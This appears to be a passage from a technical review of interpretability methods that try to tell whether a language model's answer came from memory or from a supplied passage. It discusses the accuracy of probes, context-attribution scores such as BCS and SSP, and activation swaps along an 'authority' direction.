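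If the model knew the entity, the researchers removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If the model didn't know the entity, they left its name in and removed a different entity. They then added an unfinished sentence that the name would complete. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 labelled examples per model.

The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Their main probe, which used a weighted average of the states from all layers, scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token. The highest score was 0.96, from a small neural network at the last token of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some of the information about the label but not most of it.

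Further controls tested whether the probe was detecting something other than the answer's source. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe labelled 92% of answers parametric, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage. When the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words, the main probe's accuracy fell to 72% and the neural network probe's fell to 54%. The probes were therefore partly sensitive to whether the answer appeared in the text, although the researchers had not checked that all of these passages were irrelevant.

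### When both sources hold the answer

Brink and colleagues also ran the probe on questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. It labelled 87.1% of these answers contextual. They conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the context when either source would be enough.

But the probe had never seen an example like this in training.

| Example | Answer in the passage | Answer in memory | Source the model used |
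|---|---|---|---|
| Training, labelled contextual | Yes | No | Context |
| Training, labelled parametric | No | Yes | Memory |
| Both sources available | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

In the training examples, the model used the passage whenever it contained the answer and recalled the answer otherwise. A probe could therefore score well on them by detecting either which source the model used or whether the answer was in the passage. When both sources are available, a probe that detects only whether the answer is in the passage would label it contextual even if the model had recalled it. The 87.1% result still shows that the probe wasn't simply detecting whether the model knew the fact, since the model knew all of these facts.

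The probe also has no label for "both". A probability of 0.5 means that it is uncertain which of the two labels applies, not that each route supplied half of the answer. For example, neither label is right if recall adds 4 points to the lead of "Paris" and copying adds 6.

The probe does seem to detect something besides availability. On conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, it scored 0.77 to 0.81 without further training, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probes. Every prompt stated a false answer, and the model always had a different answer in memory, so availability didn't vary. But the model's answers did vary, so the probe may have detected whether the answer matched the text, as with d_fixed.

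When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe labelled contextual were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong. The label can help catch answers that rely on the wrong source, but on an agreement prompt both sources give the right answer.

A probe for agreement prompts would need examples in which researchers already knew how much recall and copying had each contributed. Those labels would have to come from interventions such as blocking and transplanting, so the probe could make such measurements easier to repeat but could not replace them.

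### Scoring the context by removing it

Context-attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to the output, often by removing parts and measuring how much less likely the output becomes. Redundancy causes the same problem for them as for ablation. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four of these methods on material they had taught to models.

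The problem appears in the earlier additive example, where copying adds 6 points to the lead of "Paris", and recall adds 4 more only if the model knows the fact.

| | Lead with the sentence | Lead without it | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know the fact | 6 | 0 | 0.691 |
| Model knows the fact | 10 | 4 | 0.018 |

The sentence adds 6 points whether or not the model already knows the fact, but its score is 38 times lower when the model does. A low score could therefore mean that the sentence was irrelevant or that the model would have given the same answer without it.

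To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues finetuned three of them on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. Finetuning raised accuracy without context from 42.2% to 76.6% in LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% in Qwen3-8B. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training collection and three from the held-back one, in shuffled order.

Their first measure covers the model before finetuning. Researchers take the highest-scoring passages and calculate what share of the accuracy gained from the full context these passages can provide alone, and what share the model loses without them. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) combines the two shares:

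BCS = √(share provided alone × share lost without them)

For example, suppose accuracy is 40% without context, 80% with all passages, 70% with only the top passage and 60% with all the others. The top passage alone provides 30 of the 40 points gained, or 0.75. Removing it loses 20 of the 40, or 0.5. The BCS is √(0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.61. The methods scored between 0.13 and 0.70, depending on the model and the number of passages.

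The second measure, cross-model consistency (CAC), compares how a method ranks the passages before and after finetuning, giving the top ranks the most weight. The methods scored 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. A third measure, the attribution preservation score, is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so it is high only if both are. It never exceeded 0.48.

A low CAC alone can't show that the methods were wrong. Trinh and colleagues treat it as a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. But the model may rely on the passage less once it has learned them, and a method that measured use correctly should then change its ranking.

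The last measure, source separation precision (SSP), is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as familiar from training or new. The methods produce only scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that label low-scoring passages as familiar and high-scoring ones as new. No method's SSP exceeded 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. The scores separated the two kinds of passage no better than chance, no matter where the cutoff was set.

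One of the four methods, TokenShapley, compares the internal states of the answer with those of the context instead of measuring changes in probability. Its scores changed only slightly after finetuning, but it distinguished the sources no better than the other three methods did.

The result is good evidence against treating a low score as a sign that the model used its memory, but weaker evidence about whether the source is detectable in principle. The labels record whether the model had trained on a passage, not whether it used its memory of it to answer the question. The SSP test also kept only questions that the finetuned model could answer without context, so removing either kind of passage may have made little difference.

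### A signal the model can hold without using

Even if researchers could read the source perfectly from a signal, that signal might not influence the answer. Shih and colleagues report one case in which a readable signal affects the model's choice of source and another in which it seems to have almost no effect.

The swaps of authority values mentioned earlier used questions about the colours of things. A high-authority prompt might state that "the grass is definitely purple", and a low-authority prompt might call the same claim an unverified rumour. If s is the authority direction at a layer, the swap was:

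new low-authority state = old state + (z_high − z_low) · s

Here z is the size of a state's component along s. They also made the reverse swap. If p is the share of prompts on which the model follows the context, they measured the effect as:

gap closed = [(p_low after swap − p_low) + (p_high − p_high after swap)] / (p_high − p_low)

Swapping at eight layers closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, but the formula adds the effects of both swaps, so a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, each swap reproduced about 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. These effects are partial, but they suggest that the models normally use the signal.

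The directions came from agreement prompts, so the result also shows that a model can represent something relevant to the choice of source even when the sources agree. It doesn't show whether higher authority makes copying contribute more on those prompts.

The signal behaved differently on facts about states and countries. Shih and colleagues estimated the authority direction in Qwen2.5-7B on one kind of fact and tested it on the other. It separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.995 and 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a random high-authority prompt scores above a random low-authority one. The wording also changed how often the model followed the context, by 45.4 percentage points for countries and 49.2 for states.

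Yet swapping values along the direction had almost no effect. The researchers tried each of the model's 28 layers separately, and the largest effect was 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states. When they chose the layer by cross-validation, the effects were 0.001 and −0.008.

The model may still use authority on these facts in another way. The researchers tested only one layer at a time here, and in the colour task, swapping at one layer had less effect than swapping at eight. The model may also rely on a different direction for each kind of fact. But an experimenter who saw only the near-perfect AUROC would have expected the direction to matter much more than it did.

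A probe that perfectly separates copied from recalled answers could also be detecting a by-product of having the answer in the prompt, one that no later component responds to. To check, an experimenter could swap the values along the probe's direction between two runs that both end in "Paris", then block copying in each. If the direction controls how much copying contributes, the loss from blocking should change with the swapped values. If the loss stays the same, the probe still separates the runs, but there is no sign that the model uses the difference. The transplant test doesn't need this step because it moves what the recall heads wrote and directly measures its effect on "Paris".
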